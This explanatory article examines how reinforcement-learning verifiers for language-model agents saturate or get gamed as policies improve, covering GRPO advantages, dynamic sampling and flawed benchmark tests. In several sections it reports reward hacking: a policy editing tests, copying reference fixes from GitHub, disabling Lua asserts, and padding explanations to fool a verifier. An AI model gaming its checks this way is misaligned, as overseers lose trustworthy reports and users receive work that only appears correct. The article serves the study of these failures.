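# Whether a fixed reward function can keep guiding an AI agent as it grows more capable

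## How rewards guide training, and the claim that fixed ones wear out

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, largely to make the models better at mathematics, at programming and as agents, which work through long tasks by running commands and editing files. The model being trained is called the policy, or the generator when the focus is on the attempts it produces. The reward function is the rule that gives each attempt a numerical score, and the verifier is whatever checks the attempt to compute that score. A verifier can be a test suite, a proof checker, a list of grading criteria (a rubric), a second model acting as judge, or a person.

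In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the verifier is a model that predicts which answers people would prefer. In the newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores answers by comparing a final answer with a known one or running submitted code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, traces the name RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

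The policy changes at every step of such training, while the verifier usually stays the same. In June 2026 the Qwen team, which builds Alibaba's language models, concluded from its work on coding agents that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow" (Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Verification Horizon*). Judging this claim requires knowing how a score leads to a change in the model, which a single coding task can show.

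### One task, one update

GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, is a large source of training tasks. Someone reports a bug in an issue, and a programmer answers with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often contains both a fix and new tests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen team turns pull requests into tasks. A language model separates the fix from the tests, the pipeline returns the code to its state before the fix, and a building agent writes a script that outputs pass or fail. The pipeline keeps the script only if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code. It also rejects scripts that only search the source files for the expected lines, since a patch can contain those lines and still not work.

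In an invented example, a date library adds one month to 31 January and returns 3 March. According to the issue, it should return the last day of February. The policy gets the issue and the code and makes eight separate attempts, each producing a patch. The attempts differ because the policy draws each word at random from a range of likely ones. The script runs the tests on all eight patches. Three pass and earn a reward of 1, and five fail and earn 0.

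The average reward is 0.375, so each passing patch is 0.625 above average and each failing patch is 0.375 below. That difference, usually divided by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, is the group-relative advantage, and it sets the direction and size of the update. Training raises the probability of the words and commands in the three passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other five. The slightly changed model then attempts the next task. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used the same scheme with sixteen attempts per question and 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. Its version limits how much one update can gain from changing the model and adds a small penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference copy.

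Those eight numbers are the update's only information about the quality of the work. An elegant patch and an ugly workaround are reinforced equally if both pass. Each patch is compared only with the others in its group, so if all eight had passed, each would have scored exactly the average and the task would have provided no training signal.

### What the tests miss

The maintainers of the date library want month arithmetic that works for every date, breaks nothing else and leaves the code readable. That is the intent, or true reward. The tests replace it with a proxy reward that a machine can calculate, perhaps by trying three dates in January.

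Now suppose a patch adds a special case for the end of January, leaves 31 March broken, and still passes the tests. This is an accepted error (a false positive), and the update makes the special case more likely next time. A false rejection (a false negative) pushes the policy away from work it ought to repeat. The Qwen team found one in a genomics project called cgbeacon2. The instruction was only "Code to delete a dataset", but the test required an output message with a spelling mistake in it, so a working solution that spelled the message correctly would fail. In another of the team's examples, the issue concerns a package that fails to load when an optional component is missing, but the tests check plasma-physics calculations, so the score doesn't measure whether a patch fixed the loading problem.

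Better tests of the written instruction would only partly solve the problem, because people often intend more than they write. In an example from *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating verifiers, an agent issuing a refund must also ask for confirmation beforehand and report back afterwards. These duties come from a company policy that the task statement never mentions. What counts as the intent is also partly a choice. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a success if only the answer matters, but an error that the verifier accepted if the reasoning matters too.

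A verifier with gaps like these can still be useful for a long time. In the example, the three passing patches may well be better on average than the five failing ones, in which case the update moves the policy in the right direction. Training depends on discrimination, the verifier's ability to score the better of two attempts higher. The verifier can lose this ability in two ways as the policy improves.

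Saturation is the simpler case. After more training, every patch the policy writes handles the tested dates. Only some also handle leap years properly, but all eight score 1, so the reward can no longer guide training. This can happen even when the verifier applies its own standard correctly. The Qwen team notes that a harsh judge has the same effect if it gives every attempt the same low mark.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without fulfilling the intent behind it, often at the intent's expense. The policy might edit the test file so that the check on 31 January always succeeds, or find the finished fix online and paste it in. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, guards against a different trick. One of its tasks involves an interpreter for the programming language Lua. Lua programs can test themselves with the command "assert", which stops the program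 when something is wrong. An interpreter in which "assert" does nothing would run every such program to the end, so the benchmark includes programs that must stop with an error.

The Qwen team treats reward hacking as a special kind of accepted error in which the agent actively exploits a loophole, whereas ordinary accepted errors arise passively from tests that check too little. The agent need not plan to cheat, though "actively" can suggest that it does. If one attempt in eight stumbles on the shortcut and scores 1 while honest attempts fail, the update makes the shortcut more common in the next group of attempts.

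Saturation is visible in the training log because the rewards stop changing. Hacking is harder to detect because the rewards rise as they would if the agent were improving, so someone has to read the attempts to find it. Hacking can also lead to saturation. Once every attempt uses the same hack, they all receive full marks for work nobody wanted, and the scores are equal again.

### The Qwen team's claim

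*The Verification Horizon* argues that coding agents are reversing the old intuition in computing that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Models now produce complicated solutions easily, but people struggle to tell which are right. The paper gives two reasons why this difficulty will persist. First, people cannot state their intent in full, and often discover an expectation only when they see something violate it. Second, training makes the problem worse, because a policy trained to score higher on a proxy for that intent learns to satisfy the proxy and also learns where it departs from the intent.

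From this the team draws a cycle. The verifier guides the policy well at first, but the policy then outpaces it, and reward hacking may set in. Engineers repair the verifier, and it guides the policy again until it saturates and needs more work. With the date library, the first repair might be to test on thousands of random dates, so that a patch with a special case for January no longer passes. Once every patch passes those tests, someone has to write tests for time zones or find a harder bug. The title refers to this pattern as a horizon because a horizon recedes as one walks towards it. The team therefore argues that verifier and generator must co-evolve, meaning that developers should keep updating the verifier on the improving policy's attempts.

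A reply on the discussion page for *The Verification Horizon*, apparently by one of its authors, takes a more hopeful view of the cycle. In this view, each successful hack exposes a part of the intent that nobody had managed to put into words, and so provides information about what to repair. That seems right for hacks that people notice, but it is less reassuring about hacks that go undetected.

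The team grades verifiers on three criteria. Scalability is whether the signal is practical to produce in the quantities that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the real intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the judgments remain reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, and under pressure from a policy that keeps getting stronger. The team believes most existing verifiers meet two of these criteria.

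Tests cost little to run, and persuasive writing can't change whether a program returns 28 February. But they check only a small part of what people want, and the team calls them only "relatively" robust, since an agent may be able to tamper with them. A language model acting as judge also costs little, and it can consider readability or whether a fix addresses the root cause. But it reads what the policy writes, so the policy can learn to write what the judge scores highly. Human experts notice omissions that no one listed in advance and are harder to fool, but there are far too few of them. The DeepSeek run above involved about 5.3 million attempts. At five minutes each, one reviewer would need more than two hundred working years to check them all.

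This classification rests on argument, and its boundaries aren't sharp. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out nearly the same three requirements, that a verifier be sound, efficient and robust under optimisation, but it counts program execution among the few areas where such verifiers already exist, along with proof checkers and the rules of games. The two papers disagree less than it appears. Running a program establishes soundly and efficiently what it does on a given input, but not whether that input and output were what the person cared about, which is what faithfulness in the Qwen sense concerns.

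### Three meanings of "fixed"

The phrase "no fixed reward function" covers several claims, because people hold at least three different things fixed during training, and these stop guiding the agent for different reasons.

One is the scoring rule. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) trains models on tasks such as sorting a list of numbers. For sorting, a verifier compares the model's answer with the output of an ordinary sorting program, and this rule never changes. A better rule for sorting is hard to imagine.

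If the lists always have five numbers, the policy will eventually sort all of them correctly, and its scores will stop rising even though the scoring rule is perfect. Zeng and colleagues' system therefore adds a harder level with longer lists once the policy gets at least 90% of the problems right at the current top level, and it eventually drops the easiest level. Because the saturation came from the tasks, this fixes it without changing the scoring rule.

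A fixed reward can also come from a judge, a learned model whose internal settings stay frozen while the policy trains against it. Its "rule" is whatever it responds to, including its mistakes, and nobody can read that rule directly. DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules instead of learned judges for mathematics and coding because it had observed that learned judges were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. For general helpfulness, where no rule was available, it used learned judges, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer exposure risked hacking.

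These distinctions are hard to draw in coding. The rule "Run the task's tests and give 1 if they all pass" can stay fixed for years. But each task brings its own tests, and an engineer who adds random dates to the date library's suite has changed what earns a reward on that task. One person may call this new data and another a new reward function, even though they mean the same change. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether fixed rewards last comes from this difference in terms. Evidence that a frozen judge decays is, by itself, weak evidence about a fixed rule with a growing supply of tasks.

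### Observation and generalisation

*The Verification Horizon* calls its conclusion a "core observation", but the team observed only part of it. In coding work with particular Qwen models, the team saw its verifiers (tests, rubric-based and interactive judges, user feedback and an evaluating agent) fail in specific ways, and saw repairs help. Extending these results to every reward function at every future level of capability is a generalisation. It rests on the argument that a proxy always differs from the intent somewhere and that optimisation finds the difference. The team cites theoretical work by Joar Skalse and colleagues for the stronger claim that reward hacking is inevitable, so that claim depends on what the theory proves.

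The paper's closing pages are more careful than its abstract. There, an evaluator tuned on weak generators "may fail to discriminate" among good outputs, and co-evolution is listed as a direction to explore. Testing these two versions requires different evidence. The universal claim would be refuted by a single task where a fixed rule captures the whole intent and harder instances never run out, and sorting already looks like a candidate. The modest version is that the verifiers people can build today for open-ended software work will need repeated repair as agents improve. A coding verifier that stayed useful without repair through a large gain in the policy's ability would count against this version, but sorting does not, because it isn't open-ended software work.

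## How a reward stops teaching when all attempts score alike

Saturation follows almost entirely from the formula that turns scores into updates. DeepSeek-R1's training scheme, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), calculates this for each attempt in a group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Three of the eight patches for the date library pass, which gives a standard deviation of 0.484. Each passing patch gets an advantage of +1.29, and each failing patch gets −0.77.

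If all eight patches pass, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, notes that standard implementations then set the advantage to zero. Some trainers instead add a tiny constant to the bottom, which also gives an advantage of zero. The advantage is zero when all eight patches fail, too.

*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all attempts in a group score alike, their rewards contribute nothing to the update, whatever state the model is in. If the trainer uses a KL penalty, the group contributes only that penalty, which pulls the model back towards its reference copy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had solved either in all of 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished during training, and the KL penalty dominated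 the updates.

### How often a group agrees

If each attempt passes independently with probability p, all G attempts in a group pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The group produces no signal in either case, so the chance of no signal is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is about 0.8% when the policy passes half the time, 43% when it passes 90% of the time, and 92% when it passes 99% of the time. Doubling the group size to sixteen lowers the last two figures only to 19% and 85%.

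The signal therefore fades well before the policy has mastered the task. When a policy passes 90% of the time, almost half of its groups of attempts contain no failure to learn from.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. They found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would produce no signal, because all eight would fail or all eight would succeed. As training works, a larger share of problems becomes too easy. Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, saw the number of problems on which every attempt succeeded keep rising during a run, which left fewer useful problems in each batch.

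Even small models can answer many problems in well-known training sets correctly on all or nearly all attempts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, had a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer each of 7,500 competition problems 128 times. The model was right every time on 2,455 problems and at least 121 times on another 2,147. Over 60% of the problems therefore provided little training signal even before their training began.

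### One failure in eight

When seven patches pass and one fails, the standard deviation is 0.331. Dividing by it gives the failing patch an advantage of −2.65 and each passing patch +0.38. In a group split four to four, each passing patch would get +1 and each failing patch −1. The appendix of *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also shows that this division enlarges the advantages about threefold when one result in eight differs from the rest.

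That is useful if the rejected patch is really wrong. But if it was right and the test rejected it over the wording of an error message, the update moves the policy away from a good patch and towards seven others that are no better. The rejected patch's weight of −2.65 balances the other seven at +0.38 each, so the false rejection supplies half of the group's total absolute weight and is the only reason the scores differ.

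Dividing by the standard deviation means that one false rejection can dominate a nearly unanimous group, but that group still counts for less than an evenly divided one. Bay and Yearick prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, a group's update equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between its average passing and average failing attempt. On this measure, a seven-to-one group has a strength of 0.33 and an even split has 0.50. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the division as making nearly unanimous groups "louder", which is true of the single attempt but misleading about the group.

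False rejections matter more late in training. Suppose the tests reject every incorrect patch and 1% of correct ones. About one rejection in a hundred is false when the policy is right half the time, but about half are false when it is right 99% of the time.

A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Without that division, a group that splits seven to one gives a training signal 44% as strong as an even split does, compared with 66% under GRPO. A group whose attempts all score the same still gives no signal. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, the division raises the share of training weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Neither method is clearly right, because rare failures on easy problems can be the verifier's mistakes or the agent's last real faults. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds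 that GRPO tends to penalise real failures on easy problems too little, because they look more common in a small group than they are.

### Judges that rank correctly and teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that learned judges, or reward models, can also have this problem, even though their graded scores seldom tie exactly. People usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it puts two answers in the right order. Accuracy ignores the distance between the scores. Reward variance measures how spread out the scores are over the answers that the current policy is likely to give. A reward model that gives three likely answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order is perfectly accurate but has almost no variance.

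Their main theorem sets a minimum on the training time needed to raise the average reward on a task by a chosen amount. The minimum is inversely proportional to the cube root of the starting policy's average reward variance across the training tasks, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes the minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy that training maximises. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the slope of the objective shallow. The new proof shows that the slope also can't steepen quickly, so the policy stays in a nearly flat region.

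The theorem covers rewards within a fixed range and ordinary language models, which choose each word from a probability distribution. It assumes that training follows the exact slope in infinitely small steps, while real training estimates the slope from samples. The constant depends on the length of the answers, the strength of the KL penalty, and how sharply the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If that sensitivity grew a lot during training, it could make up for low variance, though the team's experiments suggest it doesn't.

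Two further results require a simpler, "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it fast. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good answer far above all the others, even though it ranks the others in the wrong order. There are also pairs of reward models that suit opposite policies. Each model rewards a different good answer, so it works for policies that already produce that answer fairly often and barely changes policies that almost never do.

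Razin and colleagues used one high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters against five other reward models, the true reward, and a version of the true reward that kept the same ranking but squeezed the scores together. The squeezed version was perfectly accurate, but training against it raised the true reward much more slowly than training against the less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gains best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward functions, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful in general.

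For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect proxy beat training on the true reward. In longer runs this could reverse, because with the proxy the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell through reward hacking. The team also trained several Pythia and Llama models against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four produced the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

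The theory describes training that maximizes the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would turn scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 into full-sized advantages. This might avoid part of the slowdown, but it would amplify the judge's random errors just as much. Dividing doesn't help with pass-or-fail tests, because low variance there means that in most groups every attempt gets the same score.

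The result about pairs of reward models matters most when the reward model is fixed. Late in training, a policy is in effect a different policy from the one at the start, so a reward model that suited it early on may not suit it later. But the theorem proves only that such mismatches exist, not that a policy tends to move into one as it improves.

### An experiment that measures the true reward

On most tasks, nobody knows the true reward of each attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can calculate it. The task uses gates, which are sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains passwords. Only 124,416 combinations of features are possible, so the program can check them all. The model receives a situation, the rules and the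 gate's decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

To score an explanation, the program first finds every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but would no longer do so if any one feature were removed from the set. The program then identifies the features the explanation cites and measures their precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with deductions for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. One explanation from the experiment cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its true reward was 0.55.

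The team then made seven kinds of degraded verifier by spoiling one part of this calculation at a time. Before any training, they measured each verifier's selection error. They wrote test explanations of known quality and counted how often the verifier gave the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. Selection error is the reverse of discrimination, so 0 means the verifier always ranks correctly and 0.5 means it does no better than a coin toss. They also recorded whether each verifier was optimistic (scoring above the true reward on average) or pessimistic.

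Arunkumar and colleagues took a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from sample explanations and trained it against each verifier for 150 steps. Each step used eight attempts and group-relative advantages, and the exact reward scored every attempt in the background. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on 96 situations from gates it never saw in training. The table gives the results, with two values where the team ran a setting twice.

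| Verifier | What it does | Selection error | Steps without signal | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Calculates the true reward | 0 | 11; 24 | 0.838; 0.905 | Improvement |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the reasons and checks the decision word | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 | Starved |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 68; 51 | 0.667; 0.639 | Hacked |
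| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 | Diluted |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0; 0 | 0.678; 0.648 | Diluted |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 | Diluted |
| Coarse | Confuses features within a group | 0.036 | 9; 12 | 0.844; 0.806 | Mostly harmless |
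| Stale | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | 16; 4 | 0.875; 0.840 | Harmless |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 | Harmless |

With the outcome-only verifier, almost every attempt named the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no signal. The team calls this starvation. The true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the measurement error. The model still had plenty to learn, since training with the exact reward raised the same starting model to an average of 0.871.

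Training against the sufficiency verifier led to reward hacking. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the unseen gates while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, because an explanation that cites nearly everything almost always cites enough. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the hack. Many steps also produced no training signal (68 in the first run and 51 in the second), probably because whole groups of padded explanations got full marks.

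Noise that caused each feature to be misread 15% of the time corrupted the scores of about 80% of attempts. The scores always differed, so every step had a signal, but much of the difference was unrelated to quality. High reward variance therefore doesn't guarantee useful training.

The harmless verifiers often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked attempts in the right order, and a group-relative update depends largely on order. Early in training, for example, the judge scored attempts well above their true reward, which led the team to expect hacking, but its selection error was low and it did no measurable damage.

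Across the runs, damage rose with selection error multiplied by the share of steps that had a signal. For the same product, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The formula predicted only about half the damage in the outcome-only run, which suggests that a run with little signal can do harm in ways that selection error doesn't capture.

The team repeated the experiment with different software and added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier again did damage in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, far below the original average of 0.218. The team tested several explanations for the gap, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, and none accounted for it. Outcome-only runs also varied unpredictably. One lost 0.019 and its repeat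 lost 0.094, as much as a hacked run, so a model can still get worse when its reward no longer separates one attempt from another.

These results show how each failure can happen, but they give little evidence of how often or how badly it happens elsewhere. No model had more than about four billion parameters, and several settings had only one run. The task was narrow and nothing like the work of a coding agent that spends hours on a large project. A program determined which features an explanation cited, and the team checked that program with a language model rather than with people.

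### Mastered tasks and missed faults

Equal scores can mean that the policy has mastered the task or that the verifier misses the remaining faults. The training log looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a stricter check of the same attempts.

The outcome-only run was a case of missed faults, because the exact reward differed between attempts on nearly every step. The team ran into the other case with 14 sets of public access rules from real software projects. Decisions under these rules usually depended on only one or two features, and the model scored 0.759 before any training. Even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. A better verifier could not have helped, because the one used already measured the true reward.

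Attempts can also score alike because the policy has stopped varying them. In an earlier trial on the same public rules, initial training had left the model writing one fixed text for each prompt, so the attempts in every group were identical, whether the text was good or bad. Yu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in mathematics, where some groups became nearly identical early in training. They loosened the limit on how far one update can raise the probability of an unlikely word, and the answers became more varied.

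A model can also learn more from problems it has nearly mastered. Kim and colleagues trained their model on 2,147 problems that it nearly always solved, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 40.6% to 40.7%. They then took one of the model's rare wrong answers to each problem, cut it off at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and had the model continue from there. Training on the same problems in this way raised the average to 44.5%, slightly more than the 44.0% from an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty. However, the model became a little worse at building on correct openings, and the gains eventually levelled off until the team collected fresh mistakes from the improved model.

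In that experiment, a new starting point restored the signal with the same answer key and scoring rule, as longer lists do in sorting. When the verifier doesn't detect the remaining faults, someone has to change what it checks.

### Throwing away the silent groups

Engineers usually respond with dynamic sampling, which Yu and colleagues introduced in DAPO, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The trainer samples sixteen attempts at each problem and discards the problem if all sixteen are right or all are wrong. It keeps drawing new problems until it has filled the batch with problems that have both right and wrong attempts.

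Dynamic sampling makes training more efficient. Groups whose attempts all score alike take up space in a batch without adding any signal, which makes the update smaller and noisier. In the team's tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42% on a 2024 mathematics competition with all their other changes, and 50% after they added dynamic sampling. The extra attempts didn't noticeably lengthen training, because the model needed fewer steps.

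A small comparison, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), found that DAPO's filtering rule used more resources without improving accuracy. The paper attributes this to the rule sometimes removing the correct answers to a problem and keeping worse ones. But the published rule keeps or drops all the answers to a problem together, so the explanation doesn't fit it, and the result may reflect a different implementation.

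Dynamic sampling only selects among signals that the verifier already produces, and it discards a growing share of groups as the agent masters its tasks. At a 99% pass rate, a trainer using groups of eight needs on average about thirteen groups, or 104 attempts, to find one that contains a failure. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling pushes training towards problems of middling difficulty, because it drops most groups from both very hard and nearly solved problems. Its own method makes more attempts where signals are rare. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews other remedies, including one that calculates advantages from the model's uncertainty about each word, and calls finding a principled signal in groups with equal rewards an open challenge.

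Discarding uniform groups does not correct faults that the verifier misses. If eight patches all pass the January tests but five of them break in leap years, the trainer discards the group, even though a better test would have scored the patches differently. In the outcome-only experiment, searching for mixed groups would have found more attempts that differed in the decision word or in length, but the reasons would still have gone unchecked. If every attempt uses the same hack, the trainer discards that group too, so it neither reinforces the hack nor removes it.

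The filter can also concentrate the verifier's errors. Suppose the policy now writes only correct patches, but the tests still reject one correct patch in a hundred. In most groups, every patch passes, so the trainer discards the group. Every group it keeps contains at least one false rejection, so the policy learns from the tests' mistakes throughout the batch.

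## Why a verifier suited to weaker models misjudges stronger ones

A verifier's verdicts can become less informative as the policy improves, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a test suite accepts 98% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones, and a policy that is right half the time submits 10,000 patches. The suite accepts 4,900 of the 5,000 correct patches and 250 of the 5,000 wrong ones. It rejects the other 4,850, of which only 100, or about 2%, are correct.

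Now the policy improves until 99% of its patches are correct. The suite rejects 2% of the 9,900 correct patches (198) and 95% of the 100 wrong ones (95), so 68% of the 293 rejected patches are correct.

The correlation between verdict and truth falls too. If p is the policy's true success rate, the suite accepts a share a = 0.98p + 0.05(1 − p) of all patches, and the correlation is

(0.98 − 0.05) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(a(1 − a))

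At p = 0.5, a is 0.515 and the correlation is 0.93 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4998, or 0.93. At p = 0.99, a is 0.9707 and the correlation is 0.93 × 0.0995 ÷ 0.1687, or 0.55.

| True success rate | Share of rejected patches that are correct | Share of accepted patches that are wrong | Correlation of verdict with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4.9% | 0.93 |
| 90% | 16% | 0.6% | 0.88 |
| 99% | 68% | 0.05% | 0.55 |

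The third column moves in the opposite direction. As the policy improves, accepted patches are more likely to be correct, so the same test suite gets better at selecting good patches to imitate, but its rejections become less useful to learn from.

The test suite passes 98% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones, and its ability to tell correct patches from wrong ones doesn't depend on the policy's success rate, p. Given one of each, it scores the correct patch higher 93.1% of the time (0.98 × 0.95), ties them 6.8% of the time and scores the wrong one higher 0.1% of the time. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.93p, which rises whenever the policy gets more patches right. If the suite's mistakes were random, a trainer could average them out by sampling more attempts.

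A test that requires a misspelled message rejects the correct spelling every time, and a policy can learn to produce the misspelling. When 99% of patches are correct, the test suite still withholds 2.93 percentage points of reward. Fixing the wrong patches would recover at most 0.95 of those points. The other 1.98 come from correct patches that the suite rejects, so about two-thirds of the reward still available is for fitting the tests' peculiarities.

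### What remains when strong models fail

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used evaluation for coding agents, shows something similar for whole tasks. It contains 500 real GitHub issues, each with tests that a patch must pass. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, reports that 93 annotators had screened 1,699 candidate tasks, flagged 61.1% of them for tests that might reject a valid patch, and kept 500.

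In February 2026 OpenAI published a new audit. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks because models did not solve them consistently over repeated runs, and that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found tests that required one particular implementation and tests for behaviour the issue never mentioned. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, cites OpenAI's estimate that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

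That percentage applies only to the tasks on which models struggled, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Selecting these tasks also makes the result informative. A weak model fails most tasks because it lacks the ability to solve them, and an unfair test is hard to spot among so many real failures. Once models solve most of the fair tasks, the unfair ones make up much of what is left, so the score depends less on ability and more on whether a model guesses what the tests require.

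SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has needed similar repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision of its 731 public tasks. In one round of checks, a language model and a human auditor compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, and another model examined why four agent setups had failed. These checks flagged 200 tasks. Engineers revised the flagged tasks until about 700 of the 731 passed a repeat audit, but they could not get about 30 to pass by editing the task alone.

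The revision also blocked network access, because a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up. This weakness was there from the start, but a model that couldn't find the published fixes wouldn't have exposed it.

Developers use both benchmarks to compare finished models, so faulty tests in them do not show that any training run went wrong. But training sets built from issues and pull requests have similar faults. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team sorted tasks from SWE-ReBench by how often one of its models solved them. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved. A trainer who treats unsolved tasks as the next challenge for an improving policy may therefore be choosing the tasks with the least reliable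 rewards.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. Language models from two families rated the tests' assertions, and the team ran code to check the assertions the models flagged. It found tests liable to reject valid solutions in 82% of 726 tasks that another project's annotators had marked as going beyond the issue, and in 37% of 1,149 others. People checked only a sample of these verdicts, so the percentages depend heavily on the models' judgment.

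### Wrong patches that pass

Tests that reject good patches can also accept bad ones. *RoboBugBench* cites a finding that 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks have at least one incorrect patch that passes the tests. These incorrect patches were found by deliberately searching for them, so the figure does not mean that 77% of passing patches are wrong.

Studies of patches that agents submitted give lower figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that on average 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect. A separate manual study of 251 patches by an agent using GPT-4 on the original SWE-bench found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. Both kinds of measurement matter for a training reward, because training would reinforce the errors agents already submit, and a policy could still learn to exploit the wrong patches that exist for most tasks.

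Adding tests can catch wrong patches that the original suite accepts, but it can also cause correct patches to be rejected. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests for code that the original suite never runs, then has a model write plausible wrong patches and adds tests that catch them. The stronger suites rejected 19.8% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). Before that evaluation, the team inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 where the new tests required details specific to the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out, the 19.8% still depends on the revised suite being right, so some of the rejected patches may be correct.

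Such tests may wrongly reject a strong model's work more often than a weak one's if the strong model more often finds valid solutions that differ from the reference, but none of these audits measures this. They show faults that the tests always had and that stronger agents made more visible. When a language model is the judge, the error rates themselves change.

### Mistakes that look like correct work

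Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how well language models judge one another's solutions. They used GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each model both generated solutions and judged them. The test set had 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 problems testing college-level knowledge, and 901 requiring reasoning about ordinary language, all with known answers. Each model answered every problem 64 times. A judge was given a problem and one attempted solution, but not the correct answer, and wrote out its reasoning before labeling the solution correct or incorrect.

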